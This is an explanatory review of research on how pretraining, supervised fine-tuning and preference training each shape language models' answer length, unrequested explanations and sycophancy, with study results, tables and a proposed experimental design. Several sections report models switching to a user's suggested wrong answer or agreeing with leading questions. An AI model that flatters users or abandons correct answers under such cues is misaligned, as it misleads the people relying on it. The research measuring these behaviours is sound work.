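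A better test is to compare new answers obtained with and without the correction, looking at both their quality and features that the correction did not target. Researchers can train two policies from the same starting model, one with the correction and one without, or have the corrected and uncorrected reward models each choose the best of many new answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two different starting models and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Such a test can rule out shifts only in the features it measures. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed, including ODIN and the adaptive method, came with enough evidence to rule out a harmful substitution.

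Fixed tests of reward models still help predict how the trained policies will behave. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models that were better at choosing a concise correct answer over a wordy incorrect one also produced policies that controlled length better. That comparison covered only length, the feature being tested. In an experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, retraining a reward model on contrasting instructions changed its test accuracy by at most 1 point, yet people found the resulting policy useful 57.8% of the time, up from 50.9%.

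### Penalising only correct answers

A length penalty had milder side effects when researchers trained small reasoning models, including Qwen3-4B, on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Their reward was

reward = C × (1 − α × S)

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and S rises from 0 to 1 with length relative to the other correct attempts at the problem. With α at 0.4, any correct answer earns at least 0.6 and a wrong one earns nothing, however short it is. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, cutting 25 tokens under the stronger penalty gained 2 points, a large difference in a reward model's scores, whether or not the answer was right.

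The mathematics penalty also acted mainly on reasoning traces, which are much longer than the final answers. Accuracy on competition problems held up. In answers to 100 ordinary chat requests, an AI judge found no clear change in made-up claims, confusion, tone or the amount of information. The models became more likely to acknowledge in their reasoning that they had relied on a hint planted in the question.

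The models did take more shortcuts. When asked to count the spelling mistakes in a long text, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 94% to 84%, partly because it sometimes checked whole paragraphs at once instead of each word. On requests related to fraud and deception, the models gave more flat refusals and fewer that explained why. Such an explanation is unprompted content, but someone with a legitimate reason for asking could use it to rephrase the request.

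## What pretraining and example answers already contribute

Correcting the reward changes only part of what determines an answer, because pretraining and supervised fine-tuning have already set the probabilities that preference training starts from. If a model tends to explain things before preference training begins, a reward that is neutral about explanations will leave that tendency unchanged.

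### Questions and explanations in pretraining text

A lot of writing on the web answers questions. Forum users explain fixes to strangers, tutorials go through tasks step by step, and encyclopedias supply background. A model trained to predict such text may learn that explanations tend to follow questions. The evidence for this is indirect because it comes from how finished base models behave, not from experiments that vary the amount of question-and-answer text in pretraining.

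Base models probably learn how answers relate to questions during pretraining. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes fine-tuning models on answers alone, with the questions removed. This directly teaches a model what good answers look like, but not which answer goes with which question. The models still learned to follow instructions.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, found something similar without any further training. They put three examples into the prompt of a Mistral 7B base model and tested it on MT-Bench, a set of questions whose answers GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. The model scored 6.52 with no examples, 6.99 with complete examples and 6.94 with only the answers. Its score fell to 5.90 with only the questions, and to 5.04 when the answers were paired with the wrong questions.

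These results concern relevance, and a relevant answer can still be short. For explanations, the best evidence is a remark by Lin and colleagues that base models sometimes respond to a question with additional context related to it. These models also repeat the question or make up new ones. In one example, Llama 2 Chat names the Chihuahua and then gives the breed's weight and length. The base model would have chosen most of the same words, but only when given an opening that the chat model had written.

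Other results suggest that base models don't explain everything they are asked about. In the experiment by Lake and colleagues, Llama 2's base model wrote about four times as much in reply to open questions, including requests for advice, as to controversial yes-or-no questions. Any association it had learned between questions and explanations therefore depended on the kind of question.

### Why a base model's answer length is hard to define

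The base model in Lambert's example named the person who was president in 2006, then added unrelated facts. It was continuing a document, so the name did not mark the end of a reply. Tülu 3, a post-trained model, stopped after two sentences. Post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, can therefore make a response much shorter.

The result depends on how the model is tested. Lin and colleagues used a template that marked where the answer should begin and always took the model's most probable next token. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) sampled tokens at random and told the models to stay under a word limit that varied by prompt.

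| Models | Test | Base model, mean words | Finished assistant, mean words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Lin and colleagues' prompts | 167 | 258 |
| Llama 2 70B | AlpacaEval with word limits | 582 | 162 |
| Llama 2 70B | MT-Bench with word limits | 293 | 168 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval with word limits | 1,935 | 145 |
| Llama 3 8B | MT-Bench with word limits | 185 | 140 |

For Llama 2 70B, post-training lengthened answers by about half in one study and shortened them by more than two-thirds in the other, partly because the assistants followed the word limits more closely. That can't explain why the Llama 3 base model wrote ten times as much on AlpacaEval as on MT-Bench. The researchers cut its responses off at 4,096 tokens, or very roughly 3,000 words, so an average of 1,935 suggests that many responses ran until the cutoff. On MT-Bench, the sampling settings allowed less probable tokens,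 which may have given the model more chances to stop.

The same study fine-tuned the Llama 3 base model on human-written answers and then trained it with DPO on 3,200 preference pairs. The preferred answer was clearly longer in 1,894 pairs and clearly shorter in 1,083. Even so, the average response on AlpacaEval fell from 1,935 words to 202. Learning when to stop affected length far more than the raters' preference for longer answers did. A comparison that starts from the base model can therefore hide any lengthening that preference training causes.

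### Imitating an assistant from a few examples

Lin and colleagues also tried to get assistant-like answers from base models without training them. Their method, URIAL, puts a short description of a good assistant and three example answers before the user's question. Each example restates the question in a friendly way, often lists points with details, and ends with a summary. For comparison, they used plain, ordinary examples, one of which answers a question about renewable energy with little more than "Solar energy, wind energy".

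They tested these prompts on 1,000 requests. The first three rows below all come from the same Llama 2 7B base model.

| Set-up | Mean words | Mean quality score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 162 | 2.90 |
| Plain examples | 87 | 3.18 |
| Restyled examples | 200 | 4.33 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 247 | 4.47 |

Changing the examples more than doubled the length of the answers. The model could already write at either length, and the examples determined which one it used. But the researchers modelled the restyled answers on ChatGPT and similar assistants, whose frequent use of lists they attribute to reward models trained on human feedback. The experiment shows that a base model can imitate the style that preference training produces, but not that it would have adopted that style on its own.

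Fixed examples may also make a model vary the length of its answers less from question to question. With three examples in the prompt, the base model that Lake and colleagues tested wrote only 1.3 times as much for open questions as for yes-or-no ones, instead of four times as much. The ratio was also 1.3 for Llama 2 Chat but 3.6 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so post-training does not inevitably lead to a low ratio.

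Later tests were less favourable to URIAL, whose few examples can reproduce the look of an assistant's answer more easily than its quality. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on nine base models against the assistants the developers had made from those models. It scored higher on the first question of a conversation for only two of the nine, and lower on the follow-up question for all of them. With GPT-4's base model, it scored 5.04 on follow-ups, against 9.03 for the finished GPT-4. Some of URIAL's success came from the settings for generating text, which included a penalty for repetition. With those settings, the Mistral base model scored 6.61 without examples and 7.00 with them.

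### A thousand example answers

Fine-tuning on examples makes their effect permanent. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples and did no preference training. People who compared answers to 300 prompts judged the fine-tuned model's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. *LIMA* presents this as support for its "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people.

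The example answers in this case were long. Zhou and colleagues took 400 answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, excluding any under 1,200 characters as too short for a helpful assistant. Another 200 examples were wikiHow articles averaging 1,811 tokens, each with only a title such as "How to cook an omelette?" as the prompt. These articles make up a fifth of the examples but more than half of the answer text. Many of the 200 answers the researchers wrote themselves acknowledge the question before answering it.

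Human preferences affected this dataset too, even though nobody compared two answers from a model. Forum users had upvoted the Stack Exchange answers, and the researchers then filtered them by their own idea of helpfulness. A correct one-sentence answer could not have passed the filter. Training on examples like these can teach a model to write at length before preference training begins.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, tested choosing examples by length. They started with Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples with answers from DaVinci003, and kept the 1,000 longest. The table shows the average length in characters of the answers that three base models wrote on AlpacaEval after fine-tuning on different examples.

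| Example answers | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 586 | 556 | 450 |
| The 1,000 that GPT-3.5 rated highest | 745 | 540 | 502 |
| LIMA | 1,360 | 1,097 | 1,197 |
| The 1,000 longest | 1,810 | 1,104 | 937 |

A model can give long answers without preference training. Training Llama 2 7B on different example answers from the same collection tripled the length of its answers. They became longer than those of Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had trained on about 3 million preference pairs. The Chat model's answers averaged 1,479 characters.

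However, the models did not always match the length of their examples. LIMA's example answers are more than twice as long as the 1,000 longest in Alpaca, but Llama 2 7B models fine-tuned on each set wrote answers of about equal length on a separate set of prompts. The base model also mattered. After fine-tuning on the 1,000 Alpaca examples, Llama 2 7B wrote answers almost twice as long as Mistral 7B's. Some of this difference may come from answers that failed to stop. When Zhao and colleagues raised Llama 2 7B's limit from 2,048 tokens to 4,096, its average answer grew by 480 characters. Runaway answers would explain the whole increase if about 6% of answers reached the limit in both cases.

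The longer examples also seem to have made the answers better. In 71% of 425 comparisons, people told to ignore length preferred the model trained on the 1,000 longest examples to the one trained on all of Alpaca. AI judges still preferred this model when the researchers forced the other to write at least 150 tokens. As training went on, one of the models wrote shorter answers while its win rate kept rising. Long examples probably teach organisation and detail as well as length.

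The claim that later training is superficial has not held up well for abilities. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama 3 models on increasing numbers of worked solutions to school math problems. Formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling. They also compared a model trained on 1,000 of these solutions with one trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples. The model trained on the solutions got 46.5% of the test problems right, compared with 14.7% for the LIMA model. GPT-4o, acting as judge, still preferred the LIMA model's answers 84.4% of the time and the more accurate model's 0.24% of the time.

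These results support the hypothesis for style. Raghavendra and colleagues measured whether answers followed a required layout, not their length, but models may learn length just as quickly. Lambert accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and improve its scores on chat tests. He rejects the broader hypothesis because reinforcement learning can now teach base models to reason at length and do better on hard problems.

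### Habits that outlast later training

Developers assemble fine-tuning data from many separate collections, and a model can learn accidental features of each one. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, traced several such habits in Tülu 3, whose training data are public. When they asked it in English how many planets there are, it gave the number, named all eight and explained what happened to Pluto, but in Malay it gave only the number, in a short sentence. The model had learned to be brief in Malay and Indonesian, although Malay speakers are no less likely to want the names.

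The wording of a prompt can have the same effect. In some of Tülu 3's training examples, the task is to extract information from a text, the prompt uses labels such as "Context:", and the answer is a short reply such as "Yes" or "No". Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in this style without asking for short answers. Tülu 3 used 70% fewer tokens on average, often giving a single word instead of its reasoning, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which was not trained on Tülu 3's data, wrote about as much as it had for the original questions.

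These habits can also add text. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". In its fine-tuning data, 93% of the answers to problems in this format include the phrase. When the researchers fine-tuned models on the same kind of data with the phrase removed, the models never used it, so the habit doesn't come from pretraining. Most appearances of the word "elucidate" in the data come from one collection of programming tasks, and Tülu 3 sometimes responds to such formal language with unrequested code.

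Murray and colleagues then followed three habits through the versions of Tülu 3 saved after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Two of them were the brevity in Malay and Indonesian, and leaving out an introduction such as "Sure, here is the code" when a prompt contained the words "Write a Python function". The later stages strengthened some habits and weakened others, without a clear pattern, but did not remove them.

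The formula for the best policy helps to explain this. Suppose a model ends 93% of certain solutions with the stock phrase after SFT, and the reward is the same with or without it. The best policy will then also use the phrase 93% of the time, whatever the value of β. To reduce its use to 50%, the reward would have to be lower for solutions with the phrase by

β × ln(0.93 / 0.07) = 2.6 × β

or about 0.26 points when β is 0.1. This is a small penalty, but raters who are comparing two solutions that both end with the phrase have no reason to impose it.

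Example answers also limit how much preference training can lengthen a model's answers. In the earlier idealised case, the increase was proportional to the variance of the starting lengths. If nearly all the example answers of some kind are short, as they seem to be in Malay, the model will rarely write a long answer for the reward to reinforce. The same length bonus could then lengthen answers a lot in one language and hardly at all in another.

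### Assistant-written text in the training data

Each training stage's contribution is harder to isolate when an early stage uses data from a finished assistant, as Alpaca's did. This is less of a problem for LIMA, because people wrote nearly all its answers and its base model, LLaMA, came out only three months after ChatGPT, too early for the pretraining data to contain much chatbot text.

Newer base models may already have picked up habits from earlier assistants. Alibaba used earlier Qwen assistants to filter and balance the pretraining data for its Qwen2.5 models, and to write some of it, according to the developers' report cited in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Assistants might favour clear explanations when they filter text, and can pass on their own habits directly through the text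 they write.

Gupta and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with misleading cues, such as a user's remark in favour of a wrong answer, and counted how often the models switched from the right answer to the suggested one. In four model families, the base model switched at most 4% as often as the assistant, but in Qwen2.5 it switched about one and a half times as often. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the pretraining data may have contributed to Qwen2.5's unusual result, but they could not test this. Because their experiment concerned misleading cues, it is not evidence that the data made the base model's answers longer.

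Assistant-written text also reaches pretraining data when people publish it on the web. The size of its effect on the length of a base model's answers is unknown, but even a moderate effect would distort comparisons between base models and assistants. Suppose preference training once raised the average answer from 100 words to 150, and a newer base model was trained on enough of those answers to write 140 words. If the assistant built from it also writes 150, the difference is only 10 words, although preference training of the earlier models may be responsible for the other 40.

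## How to separate the effect of preference training from what came before

The same preference training can produce one assistant that explains 83% of its answers and another that explains 45%, if the first already explained more when the training began. A higher rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean stronger training. To measure the effect of preference training, researchers need a scale on which they can add that effect to the starting tendency, and an experiment in which little else changes.

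### Adding the two sources in log-odds

Suppose the reward depends only on whether an answer includes an explanation, and including one earns Δr more points. Under the earlier formula for the best policy, every answer with an explanation then gains the same factor over every answer without one:

new odds of explaining = old odds × exp(Δr / β)

The odds are the chance of explaining divided by the chance of not explaining, so a 10% tendency has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

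log-odds after training = log-odds before training + Δr / β

The first term on the right is the tendency the model inherited from pretraining and example answers. The second is the effect of preference training. If Δr/β is 2, training multiplies the odds by 7.4:

| Explains before training | Odds before | Odds after | Explains after training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.82 | 45% | 35 points |
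| 40% | 0.67 | 4.9 | 83% | 43 points |
| 90% | 9 | 67 | 99% | 9 points |

The training effect is the same in all three rows, but the rises in percentage points differ greatly. A researcher who looked only at percentage points might conclude that preference training hardly affected the third model.

In percentage points, each source's contribution also depends on which is added first. The gap between an untrained model that explains 10% of the time and the trained one that explains 83% is 73 points. If the higher starting tendency is added first, it accounts for 30 points and training for 43. If training is added first, it accounts for 35 and the tendency for 38. In log-odds, training contributes 2.0 and the tendency 1.8 in either order.

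### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that all explanations get the same reward. If accurate ones gain 0.2 points, wrong ones lose 0.2, and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of giving an explanation by 7.4 for a model whose explanations are all accurate. For a model whose explanations are wrong half the time, the factor is the average of 7.4 and 0.14, or about 3.8. The training effect then depends on what the model could do beforehand, so the two can't be cleanly separated.

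Even when the formula holds for each prompt, two models with the same average before training can have different averages after the same training. Suppose one model adds an explanation to 50% of its answers to every question, while another adds one to 90% of its answers to half of the questions and 10% of its answers to the rest. Both average 50%. After training with Δr/β at 2, the first averages 88% and the second 72%. Researchers should therefore calculate the change for each prompt before averaging.

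The formula also describes the optimum, which real training rarely reaches. Training on one kind of prompt can change answers to another kind, because the same network produces both.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) shows how much training before the preference stage can matter. The researchers took a partly pretrained version of OLMo 2 1B and continued its pretraining in six branches. Each branch trained on 500 million tokens of one kind of text, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics, or critiques of unsafe answers. This was only about 1% of the amount the model had already trained on. All six branches then went through the same SFT and DPO.

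After SFT, the web branch and the safety branch refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO on preference data that rewarded helpfulness then lowered the web branch's refusal rate by 32.2 points and the safety branch's by 24.0. The formula would predict equal falls if both branches had the same reward and the same starting refusal rate on every prompt. The branches may have started with different rates on individual prompts despite their similar averages, or the two networks may have learned differently from the same data.

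Lu and colleagues then trained the two branches with reinforcement learning to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. This reward had nothing to do with refusals, so the formula doesn't predict a change in them. The branches learned the arithmetic equally well, but the web branch's refusals fell by 16.9 points and the safety branch's by 6.1.

These models are very small, and the behaviour studied is refusal rather than explanation. The difference after DPO also shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5 when Lu and colleagues started with a version already trained on 4 trillion tokens, so it may be negligible in a full-scale assistant. But two models that behave alike after SFT can respond differently to the same preference training, so a fair comparison should start from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model).

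### Five designs in order of strength

| Design | What stays the same | What else could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Compare finished models | The test prompts | Anything the developers did differently |
| Compare checkpoints of one model | Pretraining, size and architecture | The data, method and prompt format of each stage |
| Add a base model prompted to act as an assistant | As above, with a closer match in format | Habits copied from the prompt |
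| Change only the preference data | The starting checkpoint and training method | Peculiarities of that one checkpoint |
| Cross several base models with several datasets | Each of the two factors in turn | Features that the chosen models or datasets share |

### Comparing finished models

*Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of small models from Mistral, attributes a difference in verbosity between its Instruct models and Alibaba's Qwen 3 to the fact that only Qwen 3 went through reinforcement learning for reasoning before its general reinforcement learning. This explanation is plausible, but SFT data can also change verbosity. In the same report, when the developers added long reasoning traces to the SFT data, the Instruct models began to reflect and backtrack excessively. Comparing the two model families can't distinguish these causes, and the rankings by Borisov and colleagues have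 the same limitation.

Testing more models doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat, and told them to reply with only "yes" or "no". In the main version of the test, older models tended to agree slightly more when the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when the user asked the same question neutrally. Newer models tended to agree less. GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement rose by 4 points, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell by 28.

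Parikh reports the change without naming a cause. Training against flattery is one possible cause, and OpenAI documented such training after withdrawing a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025. But newer models are also more capable, and their developers have changed much else. Many of the 106 models also share a training pipeline, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence. The trend also depended on the neutral question. It disappeared when Parikh asked "Should I go with Luna?" instead, which suggests that measuring excess length against a single idea of the minimal answer can mislead.

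### Sycophancy in OLMo 2

Comparing checkpoints of one model removes most of these differences. Gupta and colleagues also ran their test of misleading cues on the versions of OLMo 2 7B that the Allen Institute saved after each training stage. The cues were user opinions, irrelevant facts, or invented earlier replies from the assistant.

The base model switched from the right answer to the suggested one in 5.3% of cases, and the SFT model did so in 57.7%. This was the largest change between any two stages, and it came before any preference training. The SFT model's internal activations also predicted which answers would switch about as well as the final model's did (0.755 and 0.759, where 0.5 is guessing). Someone who compared only the base model with the finished assistant could easily have attributed the whole increase to human raters' preference for agreement.

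Percentage points slightly exaggerate the contrast between stages. The odds of switching rose about 24-fold during SFT. If DPO had raised them another 24-fold, the rate would have gone from 57.7% to 97%, a gain of only 39 points for an equal effect. The stages were also measured on different sets of questions, because a model could switch only on questions it had first answered correctly, and the base model answered fewer correctly. SFT remains important here despite both points, but Gupta and colleagues stress that the result comes from one training lineage.

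### Tag questions in OLMo 3 and Tülu 3

Parikh ran the cat-name test on checkpoints too, including those from three pipelines that had a version saved after every stage. The table shows two effects in percentage points. The first is how much agreement rose when the user announced a decision ("I've settled on Luna") before asking the neutral question. The second is how much more often the model agreed when the sentence ended with "maybe?" than when it ended with "right?"

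| Effect | Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced decision | OLMo 3.1 32B | +19 | +19 | +42 | +36 |
| Announced decision | OLMo 3 7B | −1 | +13 | +18 | +18 |
| Announced decision | Tülu 3 8B | +2 | +20 | +24 | +24 |
| "Maybe?" over "right?" | OLMo 3.1 32B | −3 | +7 | +18 | +13 |
| "Maybe?" over "right?" | OLMo 3 7B | +5 | +10 | +7 | +10 |
| "Maybe?" over "right?" | Tülu 3 8B | −4 | +13 | +30 | +22 |

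In the two smaller models, most of the announced decision's effect was present by the end of SFT. In OLMo 3.1 32B, SFT did not change this effect, and DPO more than doubled it. For the two tags in Tülu 3, SFT and DPO each added 17 points. Preference training can therefore be the main cause of a behaviour in one model and a minor cause in another, even when the same institute trained both. It would be a mistake to blame either SFT or RLHF by default.

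Many of the smaller changes in the table could be noise, because the margins of error are typically 7 to 10 points either way and wider for some later versions. The two largest increases at DPO are less likely to be noise. None of the open pipelines showed, at any stage, the clear resistance to "right?" seen in the newest commercial models, so their checkpoints can't explain that resistance.

### Variation in style in fiction

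Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue human-written openings of short stories, most of them from *The New Yorker*. For each opening, the researchers sampled five continuations from each checkpoint and measured how much they varied in style and theme.

| Measure for *New Yorker* stories | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
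|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in style between stories (people = 1) | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Unevenness of thematic shifts, compared with people | −8.0% | −15.1% | −22.2% | −22.2% |

SFT accounts for most of the change on the first measure, while SFT and DPO contribute equally on the second. A third measure, the variation among continuations of the same opening, fell to 0.83 of the base model's level after SFT and then to roughly 0.4 after DPO, so preference training did most of the narrowing. Which stage contributes more therefore depends on what researchers measure, even within one experiment on one model.

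The same could be true of unprompted content. For example, SFT might teach a model to open with an introduction and close with an offer of help, while DPO increases the number of caveats. A single token count would combine the two effects.

Li and colleagues don't claim to know why the variation shrank. Each stage introduces new data as well as a new method, so a change during DPO could come from the raters' preferences, the answers they compared, or DPO itself. DPO may also affect a model that has been through SFT differently from one that hasn't.

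### Giving the base model a fair test

The step from base model to SFT is the hardest to interpret, because the prompt often changes along with the model. Li and colleagues gave the base model only the opening of the story, while the later versions received it inside a chat template with an instruction to continue. They therefore treat this step as the combined effect of training and format. The comparison between SFT and DPO doesn't have this problem, because both versions received the same prompt format.

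Gupta and colleagues used the same prompts for both kinds of model. That removes differences in format, but a base model may respond poorly to a format it has rarely seen. Parikh instead gave base models plain text ending in "Answer:", but only 51% of the Tülu 3 base model's replies were a yes or a no, compared with 90% after SFT. Any other reply counted as not agreeing, which could hide an effect. If the unusable replies were equally common under both wordings, correcting for them would raise the base model's response to an announced decision from 2 points to about 4. The SFT model's response was 20 points, so the format is unlikely to explain the difference.

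A good control tests the base model in several prompt formats. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that, across prompt formats, base models match people's behaviour more closely than the assistants built from them. To study unprompted content, researchers could give the base model a bare question, a forum post, a transcript with terse example answers and a transcript with detailed ones. If it explains a lot in all four, the tendency was probably there before preference training. If it does so only after detailed examples, it is able to explain a lot but may not tend to without them, as in the URIAL experiment.

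*TuCo* (2025) uses the pretrained model as a reference to measure how much fine-tuning contributes to each response. For a finished assistant, though, this kind of measure combines the effects of SFT and preference training. It also can't show what the base model would have been like without the assistant-written text in its pretraining data.

### Changing only the preference data

The more direct approach is to train copies of one checkpoint with different preferences and compare them. Reading the training data can't replace this comparison. For example, models often write stories about a lighthouse keeper called Elias, and *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) looked for such characters in the data used to train OLMo 3. Only about 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the model's post-training data contained any of 11 telltale words. Counting these stories would not have predicted how much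 influence they had.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, come closest to isolating the effect of preference training. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on ratings from an earlier study of 1,500 people in 75 countries. They trained a second copy to also learn individual users' preferences. Two years after giving their ratings, 530 of the participants returned and talked to the models without knowing which was which.

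Given the same opening prompts, the untrained model's answers averaged 306 characters and those of its two preference-trained copies averaged 355, an increase of 49, or 16%. The study reports an increase of 71 characters, but its untrained group also includes a Llama model whose prompt described the user and whose answers averaged only 262 characters. The 49-character increase is the better estimate of what preference training added because it compares copies of the same model.

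Training on the original ratings lengthened the replies even though participants had little chance to reward long answers, since the answers they rated came from models told to stay below 50 words. In the new experiment, each extra 100 characters in a reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen, and adjusting for length removed much of the advantage of the copy trained on pooled ratings.

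Kirk and colleagues also had an AI judge score the replies from 1 to 10 on four traits. The trained models scored 0.46 higher for specific, tailored content, 0.50 higher for sycophancy and 0.63 higher for seeking a relationship with the user. They scored 0.11 lower for taking clear positions, which suggests slightly more hedging. These scores don't quite measure unprompted content, because specific advice may be exactly what the user asked for, and the judge didn't count unrequested explanations or warnings.

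Meta had already given the starting model preference training, so the 49-character increase is the effect of a further round only. All the preference data came from one source, with no contrasting set that favoured brevity, so the experiment shows that training on these ratings lengthened this model's answers but doesn't show which feature of the ratings was responsible.

The training method can matter as much as the preferences. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) found that DPO's training loss was larger on pairs where the preferred answer was the longer one. DPO therefore concentrated on those pairs, which pushes the model towards longer answers. In the *Style-Debiased DPO* experiment where ordinary DPO cut answers to 15 words, the paper's own method produced answers of 200 words at its best and 382 by the end of training. Researchers who want to isolate the effect of the data must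 keep the method fixed, then repeat the experiment with another method.

### Crossing base models with datasets

An experiment on one checkpoint can't show whether another would respond the same way. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, addressed this with a design they call cross-tuning. They fine-tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Tulu-2 is mostly conversations with an assistant, while Flan covers more than a thousand language tasks. They used three random seeds for each pairing, which makes twelve models.

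The models were tested for 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgment like those people make. In a test of anchoring, for example, the neutral prompt asks what share of something the model would allocate. The biased prompt first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. The score is the difference between the average answers to the two prompts, scaled to run from −1 to 1, where zero means no bias.

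Each model's 32 scores form a profile. Models trained on the same instruction dataset should have similar profiles if that data determines the biases, whereas models with the same base should if pretraining does. Itzhak and colleagues grouped the profiles in several ways and measured the fit of each grouping with the silhouette score, among other measures. A silhouette score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and one near 0 means overlapping groups.

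| Grouping | Silhouette score |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 |
| Same instruction data | 0.028 |
| Same pretrained model | 0.104 |
| Two groups found by an algorithm without labels | 0.104 |

Grouping by pretrained model fitted better than grouping by dataset, and as well as the algorithm's own groups. Itzhak and colleagues got a similar result when they used scores for individual scenarios. The result also held for versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. They conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining and that instruction tuning only adjusts them.

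The ordering is convincing, but a silhouette score of 0.104 is low, so the groups overlapped a good deal. The "pretraining" effect also includes the effects of all other differences between the two base models, including size and architecture. To reduce computation, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. This may limit how much fine-tuning can change a model, although the fully fine-tuned Llama and Mistral versions gave the same result.

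This conclusion and the finding that SFT accounted for most of the change in sycophancy can both be true, because the two studies answer different questions. Gupta and colleagues asked what raised the level of a behaviour, while Itzhak and colleagues asked what makes fine-tuned models differ from one another. If every dataset raises a behaviour by a similar amount, fine-tuning explains the higher level and the base model explains the remaining differences between models. In the formula, this would mean adding a similar training effect to different starting points.

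On a test of whether a conclusion's believability affects judgments of valid arguments, both base models scored close to zero. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the datasets, most of the OLMo models stayed negative and most of the T5 models stayed positive. The base model seems to have influenced the direction of the training effect, so adding a fixed training effect to a starting tendency can't explain this result.

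Cross-tuning is useful here as a method, but the researchers used it to study instruction tuning, not RLHF or any other preference training, and they didn't measure length or unprompted content. A stronger version would vary pretraining itself, as *Echo Chamber* (2025) did for mathematics. Its researchers trained small models from scratch on different mixtures of text that included answers in several recognisable formats. After reinforcement learning, each model's answers converged on one dominant format.

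### The experiment the question needs

The same ideas can apply to unprompted content. Researchers would take three base models with public pretraining data and fine-tune two copies of each, one on terse example answers and the other on answers full of explanation. This would produce six checkpoints with different tendencies before preference training, and every comparison would start from one of them.

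Next they would write pairs of answers in which only one answer includes an explanation that the prompt didn't request. All the preference sets would use the same pairs with different labels, so the text itself couldn't account for any difference in the results. In the first set, the answer with the explanation wins 73% of the time, which the Bradley–Terry formula translates into a bonus of about 1 point. In the second, it wins half the time. In the third, it wins 27% of the time. With β at 0.5, the formula predicts these shares of answers with explanations:

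| Before preference training | Labels favour explanation | Labels ignore it | Labels penalise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 10% | 1% |
| 40% | 83% | 40% | 8% |

The middle set matters because DPO may lengthen answers even when the labels don't favour longer ones. Without that set, researchers would attribute the method's effect to the preferences. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a way to find which features of answers a set of labels favours within each topic. Researchers could use it before training to catch accidental differences, such as answers with explanations also tending to have a friendlier tone.

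The researchers would run the whole experiment twice, once with pairs of answers of equal length and once with pairs in which the answer with an explanation is longer. Suppose the prompt is "Give me three ways to use up cooked rice." In an equal-length pair, one answer would give three ideas and the reasons they work, and the other would use those words for fuller instructions. If explanations increase only after training on the unequal pairs, the models have probably learned to produce longer answers. If they increase after both, the models have learned to produce explanations.

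Three seeds for each combination would bring the total to 108 training runs. That is feasible with models as small as those of Lu and colleagues, though some of the results would need checking in larger ones. The extra seeds are worthwhile because single runs can mislead: Itzhak and colleagues found that some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Several base models are needed too, because the effect of training can vary with the setting. In their work on length desensitization, Liu and colleagues found that DPO lengthened answers by anywhere from 10% to 40%.

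To measure the results, coders who don't know which model wrote an answer would mark each explanation, piece of background, caveat, restatement and offer of help, and note whether the user needed it. Some prompts should call for a single word and others for a warning or a correction, so that a model can't do well just by saying less. Token counts are worth recording, but they don't show whether a longer answer adds detail or repeats itself. In one test in *Style-Debiased DPO*, 95% of the sentences in answers of more than 1,000 words were repeats of one or two sentences.

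If the change in log-odds is about the same for all six checkpoints, preference training has a consistent effect that adds to the inherited tendency. If the change varies widely, no general statement about how much preference training contributes will be accurate, and developers will have to measure its contribution for each model.

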